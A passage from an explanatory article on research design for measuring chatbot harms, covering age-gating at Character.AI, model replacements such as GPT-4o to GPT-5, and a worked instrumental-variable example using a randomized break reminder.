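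Character.AI went further and barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations starting November 25, 2025. Researchers could in principle compare people just below and just above that age. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the service, observes that users can easily sign up with a false age. The most attached teenagers have the strongest reason to lie about their age, and those who did would appear in the data as adults.

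### When a company replaces the model

Within days, a new default model changes the replies that millions of people receive, and few of them will have chosen it. Such a switch seems useful for separating the effects of a model's behavior from differences among its users, though the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how this comparison can go wrong.

Some users could switch back to older models. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases one user who found the older models "buried in settings". People attached to GPT-4o were probably most likely to look for them. An analyst should therefore compare everyone before and after the change, rather than users of GPT-4o with users of GPT-5.

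The name of a model also doesn't reliably show which model replied. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* points out that OpenAI's system moves particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and that outsiders can't use software to test this at scale. When distress affects which model replies, comparing models in the logs again partly means comparing calm users with distressed ones.

Most published evidence on this switch comes from what people wrote about it. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) tracked a Reddit community for people with AI companions. After the release, posts about model changes rose by 0.85 standard deviations and creative posts fell by 0.69. This shows that users noticed, but studying misbehavior would require their conversations with the chatbot.

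Users may also write differently to a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people in the WildChat collection who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing had settled into a routine with the old model and became more varied with the new one, much like that of first-time chatbot users. These people chose to switch, but a forced replacement could have a similar effect. A change in the failure rate would then reflect both the new model's behavior and the change in users' messages.

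*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests that put fixed questions to several chatbots, including one from the French company Mistral. In September 2026, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions nearly tripled in length, and its average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. A change in users can't explain the difference, because the questions stayed the same. But the update merged two interfaces and altered the reasoning option, and Mistral did not state which model was behind that option.

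Mistral moved its accounts in phases, which suggests a better design for studying real users. If the order is unrelated to how people use the chatbot, accounts still waiting can serve as a comparison group for those already moved. A company could ensure this by choosing the order at random, which would give it a randomized trial at almost no extra cost, provided it kept the misbehavior rates for both groups.

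### A break reminder as an instrument

An instrumental variable changes the exposure and affects the outcome in no other way. A randomized break reminder might qualify. Suppose a company shows a reminder in a random half of 100,000 sessions that reach turn 30. It then records whether each of the 100,000 sessions passes turn 50, and whether the user receives a harmful reply at any time that evening, even in a new session.

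| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Pass turn 50 | 60% | 45% |
| Receive a harmful reply that evening | 3.0% | 2.4% |

The estimate divides the change in the outcome by the change in the exposure:

(3.0% − 2.4%) / (60% − 45%) = 0.6 / 15 = 4 percentage points.

Passing turn 50 therefore raises the chance of a harmful reply by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7 to 5.3. Distress that kept some people talking can't explain this result, because the reminder was randomly assigned. The increase still includes the effect of having more turns in which something can go wrong.

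The first condition is relevance, which means the reminder must change how long people talk. In the example, it stops 15% of users. If it stopped only 1%, the analyst would divide by a number close to zero, and a small random difference in harmful replies would produce a very large estimate.

The result applies only to users whose behavior the reminder changes. In the example, 45% continue whether or not they see it, 40% stop either way, and the remaining 15% stop only if they see it, assuming that nobody keeps talking out of annoyance at the reminder. The 4 points are the average effect of a longer session for that 15%. A person in a suicidal crisis may well press "Keep chatting", and the estimate would not apply to that person.

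The second condition, known as the exclusion restriction, is that the reminder has no other route to the outcome. It fails if the reminder alters the conversation. Suppose the reminder's text enters the model's context and makes its later replies more cautious. Among the 45% who continue regardless, the share receiving a harmful reply falls by one percentage point, which lowers the rate for the whole reminder group by 0.45 points, from 2.4% to 1.95%. The estimate becomes

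(3.0% − 1.95%) / (60% − 45%) = 1.05 / 15 = 7 percentage points.

The true effect of passing turn 50 is still 4 points for the 15% of people the reminder persuades to stop. The extra 3 points in the estimate come from dividing the reminder's direct effect, 0.45 points, by 0.15. When a reminder persuades few people to stop, this division magnifies the effect of even a slight change in content.

New York's notice that the user is not talking to a human could interrupt a romance with the chatbot or lead the user to argue about whether it is conscious. California's reminder combines that statement with advice to take a break, so it could reduce harmful replies without shortening sessions.

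Fang and colleagues' trial shows why random assignment alone does not make a good instrument. The engaging voice added almost two minutes a day compared with text, which meets the first condition. But it also changed what the chatbot said and what users disclosed, so dividing the voice's effect on dependence by those two minutes would not give the effect of each extra minute of chatting.

A company can keep the reminder out of the text the model reads, for example by showing it in a pop-up. The company can also replay the messages users sent after a reminder, with and without the reminder in the history, to see whether the reminder changes the model's responses. It is harder to check whether the reminder changes what users write, because the reminder also changes which users keep writing.
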